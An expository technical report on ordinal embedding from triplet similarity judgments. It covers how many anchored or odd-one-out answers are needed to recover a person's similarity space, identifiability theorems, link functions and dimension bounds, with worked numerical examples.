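# How many triplet judgments it takes to recover a person's similarity space

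## Triplet questions and the space they are meant to reveal

A triplet judgment is an answer to a question about how alike three things are, such as "Is a plum more like a peach or a tennis ball?" Psychologists have collected these judgments since at least the 1950s, under the name "method of triads". Machine-learning researchers adopted the method later, partly because untrained people can answer such questions online in large numbers. The usual aim is a map on which each thing is a point and things that a person finds alike lie close together. The number of answers needed depends on how many things are on the map, how consistent the person is, and what counts as recovering the map.

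In 1962, the psychologist Roger Shepard turned similarity judgments of 14 colours into a map, an example recounted by Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019) in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*. The colours formed a circle because people find violet rather like red, even though the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The map therefore needed two dimensions, although the colours varied along one physical dimension, wavelength.

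The *items* are the n things a person compares. The *similarity space* is the arrangement of those items, as points in d dimensions, that is assumed to underlie the person's answers. An *embedding* is an estimate of that arrangement, given as a list of d coordinates for each item. *Ordinal embedding* means finding an embedding from comparisons of distances, without any measured distances.

Nobody has observed a similarity space. It is a modelling assumption that each item has a fixed position and that the person answers by comparing distances, with some error. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph*, assume only that every pair of items has some degree of dissimilarity, the same in both directions. That is enough for several useful tasks that don't require a map, but recovering coordinates requires stronger assumptions.

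### Why ask for comparisons

Triplet questions require only a comparison, so there is no rating scale to calibrate. The obvious alternative is to have people rate the similarity of two items from 1 to 10, but one person's 7 can be another person's 4. Even for a single person, the rule that turns perceived similarity into a number is unknown, an objection Shepard raised against numerical estimates in general.

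Researchers also commonly hold that people are more reliable at comparing than at rating. The support for this is somewhat indirect. Kleindessner and von Luxburg base it on the finding that people compare stimuli much better than they identify a single one, and extend that to dissimilarities. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* tested the claim more directly by comparing pairwise ratings of faces with rankings within triplets, both collected from online workers. Ratings are more precise, but ranking a triplet is probably less taxing. The triplets were also significantly better at showing what was specific to the individual, which is the relevant result for mapping one person's similarity space.

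Comparisons also make it easier to pool answers from many people, because they remove differences in how people use a scale, though not differences of opinion. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *VICE* that pooling is justified if everyone in the group shares the same mental representation of the items, which is a second assumption.

Similarity tasks also don't all measure the same thing. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) ran eight tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, tasks based on response times mainly picked up visual features, sorting tasks mainly picked up meaning, and choice tasks, which include triplet questions, picked up both. The differences were smaller for abstract shapes. A map made from triplets can therefore differ from one made with another task.

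### Two kinds of question

An *anchored triplet question* has the form "Is item i more like j or k?", where i is the anchor. The answer "j" means that the distance from i to j is smaller than the distance from i to k.

An *odd-one-out question* has no anchor. The person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. As Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, this amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Take a suit, a flamingo and a car, the example in *VICE*. If the person picks the flamingo, then suit and car form the closest pair, and two anchored comparisons follow:

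- the suit is more like the car than like the flamingo;
- the car is more like the suit than like the flamingo.

If someone picks the flamingo as the odd one out from a flamingo, a suit and a car, their choice doesn't show whether the flamingo is more like the suit or the car. Each odd-one-out response can be converted into two triplets, which affects how studies report their size. For example, the Python package cblearn lists a dataset of magazine covers with 1,107 odd-one-out responses and counts them as 2,214 triplets. Two studies that both report "2,000 triplets" may therefore differ by a factor of two in how many responses they collected.

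An odd-one-out answer implies two comparisons of distance, but it gives less than twice the information of an anchored answer, which implies one. Three items have three distances between them and, ignoring ties, six possible orders of those distances from shortest to longest. Suppose all six are equally likely beforehand. An anchored answer shows which of two distances is shorter, which leaves three orders and gives one bit. An odd-one-out answer shows which of the three distances is shortest, which leaves two orders and gives log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. It gives less than two bits because the two comparisons overlap. Once we know that the suit is closer to the car than to the flamingo, the chance that suit and car are the closest pair rises from one third to two thirds. Both bit counts are upper limits, because a person who hesitates or guesses supplies less information.

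The three anchored questions about three items have eight possible combinations of answers, but only six match an order of distances. The other two are circular. For example, a person might answer that A is more like B than like C, B is more like C than like A, and C is more like A than like B. No map, in any number of dimensions, can satisfy all three answers.

A person's answer can change with the third item without contradicting a fixed map. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, a study of 600 images of materials, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. Both answers fit a map on which tin is nearer to chrome than moonstone is, and paper is further away. It is harder for a fixed map to account for answers when the third item changes what people attend to. Zheng and colleagues imagine a tomato shown with a lipstick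 and a rock. Someone may pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. If attention shifts from question to question, distances on any single map are a kind of average over contexts.

Muttenthaler and colleagues speculate that when a question has an anchor, people are tempted to compare the other two items only on the anchor's most prominent feature, whereas an odd-one-out question forces them to weigh all three pairs.

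### Counting the questions

With n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 different sets of three. Each set yields one odd-one-out question and three anchored questions, one for each choice of anchor.

| Items | Odd-one-out questions | Anchored questions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,960 | 14,880 |
| 45 | 14,190 | 42,570 |
| 1,854 | about 1.06 billion | about 3.18 billion |

At four seconds each, one person could answer all the odd-one-out questions on 32 items in five and a half hours, which is unpleasant but possible. With 45 items, researchers already tend to divide the questions among participants. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* describes an experiment that split the 14,190 questions into 43 groups of 330 and gave each participant one group. With 1,854 items, one person answering without a break would need about 134 years.

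THINGS, a large collection of object pictures, covers 1,854 objects. Zheng and colleagues had 1,450,119 odd-one-out answers on it, a little over 0.13% of the possible questions. The set of answers has since grown to 4.7 million, according to *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), but that is still less than 0.5% of the possible questions.

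So researchers ask only a sample of the questions and hope to infer the remaining answers from the map. This is reasonable if the modelling assumption holds. The number of questions grows with the cube of n, but a map of 32 items in a plane has only 64 coordinates, which determine the answers to all 14,880 anchored questions.

### Fitting an embedding

The fitting starts from nothing: a computer places the n points at random in d dimensions. It then needs a score for how well the current positions agree with each answer. For that, a researcher chooses a *link function*, the rule that turns a difference in distance into the probability of each answer. A common choice is the logistic function, which Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) use as their example in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*. Write D for the squared distance from i to j minus the squared distance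 from i to k. The probability that the person answers "j" is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(D)).

If the two distances are equal, D is zero and P is one half. If j is much closer, D is very negative and P is near 1. This fits the intuition that people rarely get easy questions wrong and often give inconsistent answers to close ones. The score for an observed answer "j" is the logistic loss, −ln P = ln(1 + exp(D)). It is near zero when the positions clearly agree with the answer, and it grows roughly in proportion to D when they clearly disagree.

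Next, the computer moves the points a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one answer "j", calculus gives three moves, each with the same multiplier m = 2 × (step size) × (1 − P):

- j moves towards i, by m times the gap between them;
- k moves away from i, by m times the gap between them;
- i moves by m times the arrow that runs from k to j.

In an example update, i starts at (0, 0), j at (2, 0) and k at (0, 1), and the person says that i is more like j than like k. The random start places i closer to k instead. The squared distances from i to j and k are 4 and 1, so D = 3, P = 0.047 and the loss is 3.05. With a step size of 0.1, m is about 0.19.

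| Item | Before | Move | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| i (anchor) | (0, 0) | (+0.38, −0.19) | (0.38, −0.19) |
| j | (2, 0) | (−0.38, 0) | (1.62, 0) |
| k | (0, 1) | (0, +0.19) | (0, 1.19) |

The squared distances are now 1.57 and 2.05. P has risen to 0.62, the loss has dropped to 0.48, and i is closer to j than to k, as the person said. An answer that the map already fits changes it little. If the same answer comes up again, the factor 1 − P will be 0.38 instead of 0.95, so the points will move much less.

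That factor is easy to get wrong. Künstle's *Comparison-based Machine Learning in Python*, the release page of cblearn, lists a correction to one of the package's fitting methods, which had weighted each answer by P(1 − P) instead of 1 − P. In the example above, the faulty weight would have made the push about 21 times too small. It shrinks the push most for the answers that the map fits worst.

A real fit repeats the update over all the answers, usually in small batches, until the loss stops falling. Moving a point to satisfy one answer can violate others, so the process can settle in an arrangement that no small move improves, even though a better one exists. The standard remedy, a crude one, is to try several random starts. Haghiri and colleagues ran each method from ten and kept the embedding that contradicted the fewest answers.

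Odd-one-out answers can be analyzed with the same method if each is first converted into two anchored answers, though this treats two overlapping comparisons as independent. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem with a formula that gives each of the three pairs a probability of being chosen as the most similar. They measure the similarity of two items by multiplying their coordinates on each dimension and adding the products. They also tried ordinary distances, which did slightly worse.

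A low loss on the answers used in fitting means little, because an embedding with enough dimensions will fit almost any answers, including mistaken ones. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, describe the usual symptom as few errors on the answers used and many on the rest. Researchers therefore set some answers aside before fitting and measure the share that the finished embedding predicts correctly, called the *held-out accuracy*. Held-out accuracy also helps them choose the number of dimensions, d, which nobody knows in advance. Haghiri and colleagues advise fitting in, say, one to ten dimensions and taking the smallest number whose held-out error is acceptable.

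Pure guessing scores 50% on anchored questions and 33% on odd-one-out questions, so the two kinds of accuracy are not comparable. The highest possible accuracy is also usually below 100%, because people disagree. Zheng and colleagues tested their embedding on 614 triplets that were not in the fitting data and had at least 20 answers each. It predicted 63.7% of the answers. The best any model could have done, by always giving the majority's choice, was 67.3%. The embedding therefore covered about nine tenths of the range between guessing and the best possible score.

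### Three meanings of "recover"

Researchers who write of recovering a similarity space may mean quite different achievements.

Under the strictest standard, every comparison must be right, including the near-ties. According to *Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (2018), if the questions are chosen at random, this takes on the order of n³ answers in the worst case, which is essentially all of them.

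Predicting most new answers is a much weaker requirement. An embedding of 32 items that gets 95% of its comparisons right still gets 744 of the 14,880 wrong, but for many purposes those errors wouldn't matter. Jain and colleagues show that, for n items in d dimensions, the number of answers needed for good prediction grows like dn log n, far more slowly than the number of possible questions. Their prediction result doesn't require knowing the link function.

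Finding the coordinates means placing the points correctly, apart from a shift, rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling of the whole map, which no comparison could detect. With few items, getting every comparison right does not guarantee this. If three items sit on a line at 0, 1 and 3, moving the last one to 10 changes the shape considerably but leaves all three anchored answers the same. Correct comparisons guarantee the coordinates only as the number of items grows, a result that *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) cites for points in ordinary Euclidean space. With a limited number of items, Jain and colleagues need to know the link function to recover the distances exactly, because the extra information then comes from how often a person gives each answer.

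## What triplet answers can and cannot determine

Suppose a person answered every possible triplet question about a set of items, each as many times as needed. A property of their similarity space is *identifiable* if those answers would determine it, meaning that any two spaces that produce the same answers must match in that property. Finding two spaces that produce the same answers but differ in a property is enough to show that it isn't identifiable.

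Whether two similarity spaces produce the same answers depends on whether the person ever errs. Someone who never errs reveals only which of two distances is smaller, however often the question is repeated. Repeating the question to someone who sometimes errs reveals more, because how often they give each answer depends on how much the two distances differ. The classical theorems assume a person who never errs.

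### Movements that change no answer

If item A is at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), the distances are 3 from A to B, 4 from A to C and 5 from B to C. So A is more like B than like C, B is more like A than like C, and C is more like A than like B. Moving, rotating, reflecting or enlarging the triangle changes none of these answers. These changes are similarity transformations, which *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) defines as those that multiply every distance by the same positive number. They don't matter much, because nobody expects a similarity map to have a particular orientation.

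A bigger problem is that C can also move by itself. The three answers require only that C be more than 3 away from both A and B, and nearer to A than to B, so C can be anywhere in a region bounded by two circles and a straight line. The point (0, 400), for example, meets all three conditions.

More items create more boundaries, because each pair of other items adds a line halfway between them and two circles, each centered on one item and passing through the other. With 32 items, there are 465 lines and 930 circles, one for each of the 1,395 anchored questions that involve C. The cell in which C can move is then usually tiny, but it shrinks to a single point only if two of the compared distances are exactly equal.

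Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, estimated how far points can move without changing any triplet answer. If n points lie at random in a square or cube with sides of length 1, some of them can move by roughly 1/n². A point is stuck only if it belongs to a triangle with two sides of almost equal length. There are about n³/6 triangles, and the chance that a given triangle has two sides whose lengths differ by less than 1/n² is about 1/n². If the allowed difference is slightly smaller than 1/n², there are too few such triangles to include every point, so some points are free to move. For 32 items, that movement is about a thousandth of the side of the square, far too small to detect given ordinary human inconsistency.

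No finite set of comparisons determines the coordinates exactly. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) gives this as the reason for scoring an embedding by the comparisons it correctly reproduces instead of by its coordinates.

Even with many items, triplet answers can leave some distances largely undetermined. In another example from Ellenberg and Jain, half of the items lie close to 0 on a line and the other half close to 1. Every item is nearer to its own group than to the other, so the group near 1 can move 1,000 units further away without changing any answer. They also imagine a list of words that is half colours and half animals. People will reliably say that red is more like blue than like a bird, but no number of such answers can determine whether the bird is ten times or a thousand times as far from red as blue is. The width of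 any gap between colours and animals on a map of these words therefore comes from the fitting method and its link function.

### How order alone can fix a shape

Despite all this freedom, comparisons can sometimes yield measurements. The simplest case is a line with many items spread between a left end, 0, and a right end, 1. The first item from the left that is nearer to the right end than to the left end must lie just past 1/2. The first item that is nearer to that item than to the left end lies just past 1/4, and so on. Repeated halving gives a scale for measuring positions on the line, provided that there is always an item close to the next halfway point.

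Each halving adds some error. Ellenberg and Jain show that it stays under control. Suppose that both ends are items and that no place on the line is further than α from an item. Then any arrangement with the same triplet answers matches the true one to within

2α × (log2(1/α) + 3/2),

after a suitable shift, flip and rescaling. With 51 roughly evenly spaced items, α is about 0.01 and the guarantee is 16% of the length of the line, which isn't impressive. With 501 items it is 2.3%. The formula can't improve by much in general, because there are fairly dense sets in which no item lies exactly midway between two others, and in such a set every item has some room to move.

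In a plane, Arias-Castro uses triangles to find midpoints. Suppose the items fill a whole region and are rearranged in a way that preserves every triplet answer. Arias-Castro first proves that such a rearrangement has no sudden jumps. Isosceles triangles must then stay isosceles, because if two equal sides became unequal, moving one corner slightly would produce a triplet whose answer had changed. Equilateral triangles therefore stay equilateral.

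Two equilateral triangles that share a side form a diamond. Its centre is equally far from the two outer tips, and equally far from the two ends of the shared side. The rearrangement preserves both equalities, so the centre is still the midpoint between the tips. A rearrangement that preserves midpoints everywhere keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced points evenly spaced. Because it also preserves isosceles triangles, it must be a similarity transformation.

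Arias-Castro traces this idea to Shepard, who argued in 1966 that the order of distances alone fixes the shape of a continuous region, and to earlier work on lines. But a person can judge only finitely many items. The finite version, which says that order approximately fixes the shape of a large set of points, remained a conjecture until *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2014) proved it.

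Their theorem uses comparisons of any two distances, including questions about four different items, such as "Is a plum more like a peach than a violin is like a cello?" Triplet questions compare only distances that share an anchor. Arias-Castro showed that, even with these comparisons alone, any map that agrees with all the triplets approaches the true one, up to a similarity transformation, as items fill the region.

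How quickly it does so is less clear. Arias-Castro measures progress by the largest gap, the greatest distance from any place in the region to the nearest item. With n items in d dimensions, this gap is at best proportional to n^(−1/d). If the answers cover comparisons of any two distances, the error in the map is at most proportional to the gap. For triplets, the error has only been proven to be at most proportional to the square root of the gap. Halving the guaranteed error in a plane therefore takes 4 times as many items with comparisons of any two distances and 16 times as many with triplets. In five dimensions, the factors are 32 and 1,024.

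The triplet figures are probably too pessimistic. Ellenberg and Jain proved that for points on a line, the error is nearly proportional to the gap itself, but they left higher dimensions open. These factors apply to the number of items when every question about them is answered, not to the number of answers needed.

### Circles, spheres and other spaces

Some similarity spaces seem to have a built-in shape, like Shepard's circle of colours. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, by Coda and Arias-Castro, extends the uniqueness results to items on a sphere of known radius. Because the radius sets the scale, the triplets determine the points up to a rotation or reflection.

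On an ordinary sphere, the items need to fill only a patch, but on a circle they must fill a stretch that extends beyond a half-circle at both ends. Coda and Arias-Castro give a counterexample for anything less. If the items lie on a half-circle, from 0° to 180°, halving every angle makes them span 90° but changes no answers, because items that were further apart are still further apart.

Halving the angles can change the answers on a longer arc, because the shortest route between two items may go round the other side of the circle. Suppose the anchor is at 0° and two items are at 170° and 200°. The second item is nearer, because it is only 160° from the anchor the short way round. After halving, the items are at 85° and 100°, and the first is nearer. A short arc can be rescaled like a piece of a line without changing any answers. Triplet judgments of hues from red to yellow therefore can't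 determine how much of the colour circle lies between them, even if the researcher is right that hues form a circle. A patch of a sphere can't be rescaled in this way, because the angles of a triangle on a sphere depend on its size.

All of the results in the table assume complete answers without a single error.

| Result | Comparisons | Where the items lie | What the answers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
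| Shepard, 1966 | any two distances | everywhere in a convex region | the shape |
| Kleindessner and von Luxburg | any two distances | increasingly densely in a connected region | the shape, in the limit |
| Arias-Castro | triplets | increasingly densely in a connected region | the shape, in the limit |
| Coda and Arias-Castro | triplets | increasingly densely in a patch of a sphere, or in more than half of a circle | the positions up to rotation or reflection, in the limit |

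The theorems don't cover the colours and animals, because two separate clusters don't form a connected region. A set of 30 household objects may not come close to filling any region either, which limits how far the theorems apply to a typical experiment.

They also take the kind of space for granted. Le Gouic (2019), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, points out that many other systems of distances give exactly the same comparisons. Replace each distance by its square root, for instance. Larger distances remain larger, and the triangle inequality still holds. Four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line would then have distances of 1, √2 and √3, which no longer fit on a line. They do fit on the corners of a cube:

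- item 0 at (0, 0, 0);
- item 1 at (1, 0, 0);
- item 2 at (1, 1, 0);
- item 3 at (1, 1, 1).

A person with the straight-line space and a person with the cube would agree on every triplet, and on every comparison of any two distances. Le Gouic shows that the order of the distances determines the distances themselves, up to scale, if every two points in the space have a midpoint in the space. The straight line meets this condition, but a space with square-root distances doesn't. Applying the result to a person means assuming that their concepts have midpoints, which answers about finitely many items can't confirm.

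### What the frequencies add

A researcher who knows the link function can infer distances from answer frequencies. With the logistic link, if a person answers "j" with probability P, the squared distance from i to j minus the squared distance from i to k equals ln((1 − P)/P).

This makes scale identifiable. Doubling the size of a map multiplies every difference between squared distances by four, so a difference of −1 becomes −4 and the probability of the expected answer rises from 0.73 to 0.98. The person with the larger map would answer more consistently. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) assumes a link of this kind and accordingly treats only rotations and reflections as unrecoverable, not changes of scale.

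The recovered scale is in units of the person's own inconsistency, though. If two people have identical maps but one answers more carelessly, that person's recovered map will be smaller.

Jain and colleagues show that frequencies still leave one number undetermined. Let D now stand for the n × n table of squared distances, so that D_ij is the squared distance between items i and j. The frequencies determine differences between entries, such as D_12 − D_13, but adding 5 to every off-diagonal entry changes none of these differences. A chain of differences connects any two off-diagonal entries, so a single known distance would determine all the rest.

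For three items in a plane, even unlimited answers and a known link would not recover the shape, because they leave undetermined a constant added to every squared distance. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has squared sides of 9, 16 and 25. Adding 10 to each gives 19, 26 and 35, the squared sides of another triangle that is noticeably closer to equilateral. The differences between squared sides are the same in both triangles, so a person would give each answer just as often with either map.

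With more items, the missing number comes back. Jain and colleagues prove that whenever n is greater than d + 2,

D = C + λ2(C) × J.

The symbols mean the following:

- J is a table with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.
- C is the table D after subtracting the average squared distance, σ, from every entry off the diagonal. The answers are enough to determine C.
- λ2(C) is the second-largest eigenvalue of C. An eigenvalue is a number by which a table multiplies some list of weights, leaving their proportions unchanged.

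So according to the formula, σ, the lost average, is still present in C as its second-largest eigenvalue. This is because points in d dimensions produce a very repetitive table of squared distances. Each entry D_ij is the squared length of x_i plus the squared length of x_j, minus twice their dot product. The whole table is therefore built from d + 2 ingredients, one for each of the two squared lengths and d for the coordinates. If there are more than d + 2 items, the rows must be partly redundant, so there is a list v of n weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum along every row of D is zero.

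Jain and colleagues show that the weights in v must add up to zero. Each entry of Jv is the sum of all the weights except one, which equals minus the omitted weight, so Jv = −v. Since C = D − σJ and Dv = 0, Cv = σv, so σ is an eigenvalue of C. The rest of the proof shows that it is always the second-largest.

The four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 make a good test because n = 4 is just greater than d + 2 = 3. Their squared distances add up to 20 over six pairs, so σ is 10/3.

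| Pairs of items | Entry in D | Entry in C |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 | 1 | −7/3 |
| 0–2, 1–3 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 0–3 | 9 | 17/3 |

The weights are v = (1, −3, 3, −1). The weighted sum along the first row of D is 0 − 3 + 12 − 9 = 0, as it should be. Along the first row of C, it is 0 + 7 + 2 − 17/3 = 10/3, which is σ times the first weight. The other three rows of each matrix work the same way. The eigenvalues of C are 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3, so σ = 10/3 is the second-largest. Adding σ to the off-diagonal entries of C restores 1, 4 and 9.

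With a known link, the best-fitting map converges to the true distances as the number of answers grows. This is stronger recovery than order alone allows. Four items on a line are enough, whereas the earlier theorems require ever more items.

### When the link function is wrong

No one knows a person's link function, so it matters what happens when the researcher picks the wrong one.

If the formula's only error is to underestimate how noisy the person's answers are, the mistake is harmless because it changes the size of the fitted map but not its shape.

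Lapses of attention do more damage. Suppose a person follows the logistic rule on 95% of questions and guesses on the rest. A researcher who ignores the guessing infers a difference of 0.94 between two squared distances when the true difference is 1, but only 3.65 when it is 8. People should almost never get easy questions wrong, so a few random errors on them look like evidence that the distances are less different than they are. Large differences therefore shrink much more than small ones, which distorts the map.

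Assuming the wrong link can even change the number of dimensions a researcher finds. For example, a person's items might lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the person's answers might depend on differences between plain distances, while the researcher assumes they depend on differences between squared distances. The squared distances between the cube corners above are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the plain distances on the line. The cube therefore reproduces the person's answer probabilities perfectly, and the researcher finds three dimensions instead of one. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the two models make identical predictions for every question.

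If the person answers a triplet correctly more than half the time, enough repetitions show which distance is smaller, whatever link relates distances to answer frequencies. When many items fill a connected region of known dimension, the order of the distances is then enough to determine the shape. The result depends most on the link when there are few items, because the shape must then be inferred mostly from answer frequencies.

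### Axes in the odd-one-out model

The models considered so far compare distances, so rotating the map doesn't change their predictions, and the axes have no meaning. Yet researchers who fit models to odd-one-out answers often name the axes, with labels such as "animate" or "made of metal". Whether the answers can justify these labels depends on which changes to the map leave the model's predictions the same.

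Muttenthaler and colleagues use the same measure of similarity as Zheng and colleagues, the sum of the products of two items' coordinates. Call it S_ij for items i and j. When k is the third item, the probability that a person picks i and j as the most similar pair is

exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

Put a suit at (1, 0), a car at (2, 0) and a flamingo at (0, 1). The suit and the car have a similarity of 2, the other two pairs have 0, and the model makes the flamingo the odd one out with probability 0.79. Several changes to this arrangement are instructive:

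- Rotating all three items by 45° leaves every product sum, and so every probability, the same.
- Giving all three items an extra coordinate of 1 adds 1 to every similarity. The addition cancels in the formula, so a property that all items share equally is invisible.
- Shifting all the items by 1 along the first axis raises the probability to 0.94. Unlike a map of distances, this model has a fixed origin.
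- Doubling all the coordinates raises it to more than 0.999, so scale is fixed too.

Of these changes, only rotation matters for naming the axes. After the 45° turn, the suit is at (0.71, 0.71) and the flamingo is at (−0.71, 0.71), and neither axis separates clothes from birds anymore. Triplet answers cannot distinguish the original coordinates from the rotated ones.

To choose between them, Zheng and colleagues required all coordinates to be zero or positive and penalized their total size, which pushes many of them to zero. The requirement excludes the rotated version, because the flamingo has a negative coordinate there. If at least one item lies exactly on each axis, the only change still possible is relabelling the axes.

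Many items may be mixtures, however. For example, three items could lie at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Rotating them slightly in either direction keeps all coordinates positive, so the first requirement does not fix the axes. The penalty is lowest when either the first or the third item reaches an axis, and the total of the coordinates falls from 8 to 7.16 in both cases. One solution describes the first item as pure and the third as a mixture, and the other reverses these roles. Both give the same choice probabilities. An exact tie is unlikely in real data, but the penalty might still be only slightly lower for one solution than for the other.

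The axes come from the method's assumption that objects have a few properties, each either absent or present to some degree, and not from the triplet answers themselves. They could still be correct, because people may well think of objects this way. If they do, the method has a good chance of finding the properties they use.

People's ability to give the axes sensible names is usually offered as evidence that they judge similarity along those axes, but it doesn't establish that they do. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that participants labelled the dimensions coherently, and that the method's creators hypothesized that this was because the coordinates are both positive and sparse. A description using a few positive properties would be easier to name whether or not the person had used those properties to choose.

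Reproducible axes also don't show that triplet answers alone determine them. Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced the penalty with a different assumption, that most coordinates are near zero and the rest spread widely, and their dimensions agreed better from one random start to another. That is an improvement, because axes that change with the random start are useless, but it shows only that the assumption and the data together pick out stable axes.

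Triplet answers could single out particular axes if a person's attention shifted in a known way. If someone were told to concentrate on colour, their map might stretch along a colour direction. Unlike rotation, stretching changes similarities, so comparing answers from before and after the instruction could reveal the stretched direction.

### Why the number of dimensions needs a limit

The cube corners show that adding dimensions can hide a simple structure. The same staircase works for any number of items on a line. Each new item is placed one step away in a new dimension, so n items end up in n − 1 dimensions with every comparison unchanged. Adding more items therefore doesn't help reveal the line.

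A map with n − 1 dimensions can fit any set of triplet answers about n items, as long as the answers aren't circular. Three items can all be the same distance apart in a plane, as an equilateral triangle, four can in three dimensions, and n can in n − 1 dimensions. Starting from that arrangement, each distance can be changed slightly, which is enough to put the distances in any order that matches the answers. The resulting map fits every answer, but it places all the items almost equally far apart and adds no information about the person beyond the answers themselves.

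Chatziafratis and Indyk (2023), in *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors*, asked how far below n − 1 the number of dimensions can go. They define the *triplet dimension* of a set of n items as the smallest number of dimensions in which a map can satisfy all of the set's triplets. For large n, some sets need about n/2 dimensions.

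The proof compares the number of consistent ways to answer all the triplets with the number of answer patterns that maps in d dimensions can produce. The other items can be ranked in any order by their similarity to one item, the remaining ones in any order by their similarity to a second, and so on, so the logarithm of the number of consistent sets of answers grows like (n²/2) × ln n. A map has only nd coordinates, and each answer depends on whether a quadratic expression in those coordinates is positive or negative. A standard bound on such sign patterns gives a number whose logarithm grows like nd × ln n. If d is less than n/2, there are more consistent sets of answers than maps can produce, so some sets have no map.

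The gap between the two counts is huge, so the same argument implies that almost all consistent sets of answers need about n/2 dimensions when n is large. If someone's answers about several hundred items fit in ten dimensions, we therefore learn something about their judgments, because an arbitrary set of consistent answers would almost never fit in so few. We would learn nothing about their judgments from a perfect fit in several hundred dimensions.

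A limit on d must therefore come from either a prior belief about the person or held-out answers. Without that limit, the line and the staircase describe the same person equally well.

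## How the number grows with items and dimensions

For 32 items in five dimensions, dn ln n is 32 × 5 × 3.47, or about 555, and there are 14,880 possible anchored questions. A count "of order dn log n" is some fixed multiple of dn log n, and most proofs don't give the multiple, so 555 answers may not be enough. The proofs do establish how the count grows, which depends on the kind of recovery the researcher wants. Until errors are discussed, this report assumes that the person makes none.

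### The minimum for getting every comparison right

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, derived a minimum number of judgments by adding items to a map one at a time. They assumed that once the researcher has worked out how the earlier items rank by similarity to the new one, the researcher is told the new item's exact position. This information makes the task easier, so the task without it requires at least as many judgments.

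Suppose the researcher knows the positions of k items and wants to add another. For each pair of known items, the points equally far from both form a boundary, which is a single point on a line, a straight line in a plane, and a flat surface in three dimensions. The answer to "Is the new item more like i or j?" shows on which side of that boundary the new item lies. The boundaries for all the pairs cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking of the k items. If C(k, d) is the number of regions, then

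C(k, d) = C(k − 1, d) + (k − 1) × C(k − 1, d − 1),

where C(1, d) and C(k, 0) are both 1.

The formula comes from counting the regions gained by adding the k-th item. This item creates k − 1 new boundaries, one with each earlier item. Each new boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the old boundaries cut it into C(k − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits an existing region in two. The new boundaries don't cut each other any further, because they meet only where an old boundary already passes. A point that is equally far from i and k, and equally far from j and k, is also equally far from i and j.

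Three items on a line are enough to check this. The formula gives C(2, 1) = 2 and then C(3, 1) = 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. If A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3, the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.

| Position of the new item | Ranking, nearest first |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | B, A, C |
| 1.5 to 2 | B, C, A |
| above 2 | C, B, A |

Three items can be ordered in six ways. If A, B and C lie on a line with B in the middle, ranking them from nearest to furthest from a point on that line can produce only four of those orderings. The other two put B last, which is impossible because no point on the line is further from B than from both A and C.

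In five dimensions, any ranking of up to six items is possible. With more items, the map rules out more and more rankings. There are about 8 × 10³³ ways to rank 31 items, but only about 1.2 × 10¹¹ of them are possible on a five-dimensional map. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the right ranking takes at least 37 answers with the map and at least 113 without it.

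The number of regions grows like k^(2d), so its logarithm grows like 2d log k. Adding these logarithms over all n items gives a minimum number of answers of order dn log n. For 32 items in five dimensions, the exact logarithms add up to about 714, so no method can guarantee getting every comparison right with fewer answers than that, however well it chooses its questions.

Nobody has shown that 714 answers, or even a fixed multiple of dn log n, would be enough. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that well-chosen questions achieve this growth rate. One obstacle was that they had no useful upper limit on the number of different maps, except on a line. The bound on sign patterns used above for the triplet dimension provides such a limit. It implies that 32 items in five dimensions allow at most about 2^1,757 complete sets of answers, compared with 2^14,880 if every answer were independent. So about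 1,757 bits are enough to record all the answers. Collecting them with about that many questions would require each question to split the remaining possibilities roughly in half, and such questions may not exist.

### Why random questions need nearly all the answers

Researchers often pick their questions at random. Jamieson and Nowak proved that with random questions, getting every comparison among n items right takes on the order of n³ answers, a fixed share of all possible questions.

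When a researcher places a new item among k items with known positions in d dimensions, the item's region has at least d walls. Crossing a wall would change the answer to only one question, so the researcher must ask the question for every wall. A random sample of m of the N possible questions includes all of these with probability at most (m/N)^d. For the 32nd item in five dimensions, N is 465, and the sample must contain about 405 questions, or 87% of them, for that probability to reach one half. Each new item therefore needs on the order of k² random questions, and all n items together need on the order of n³.

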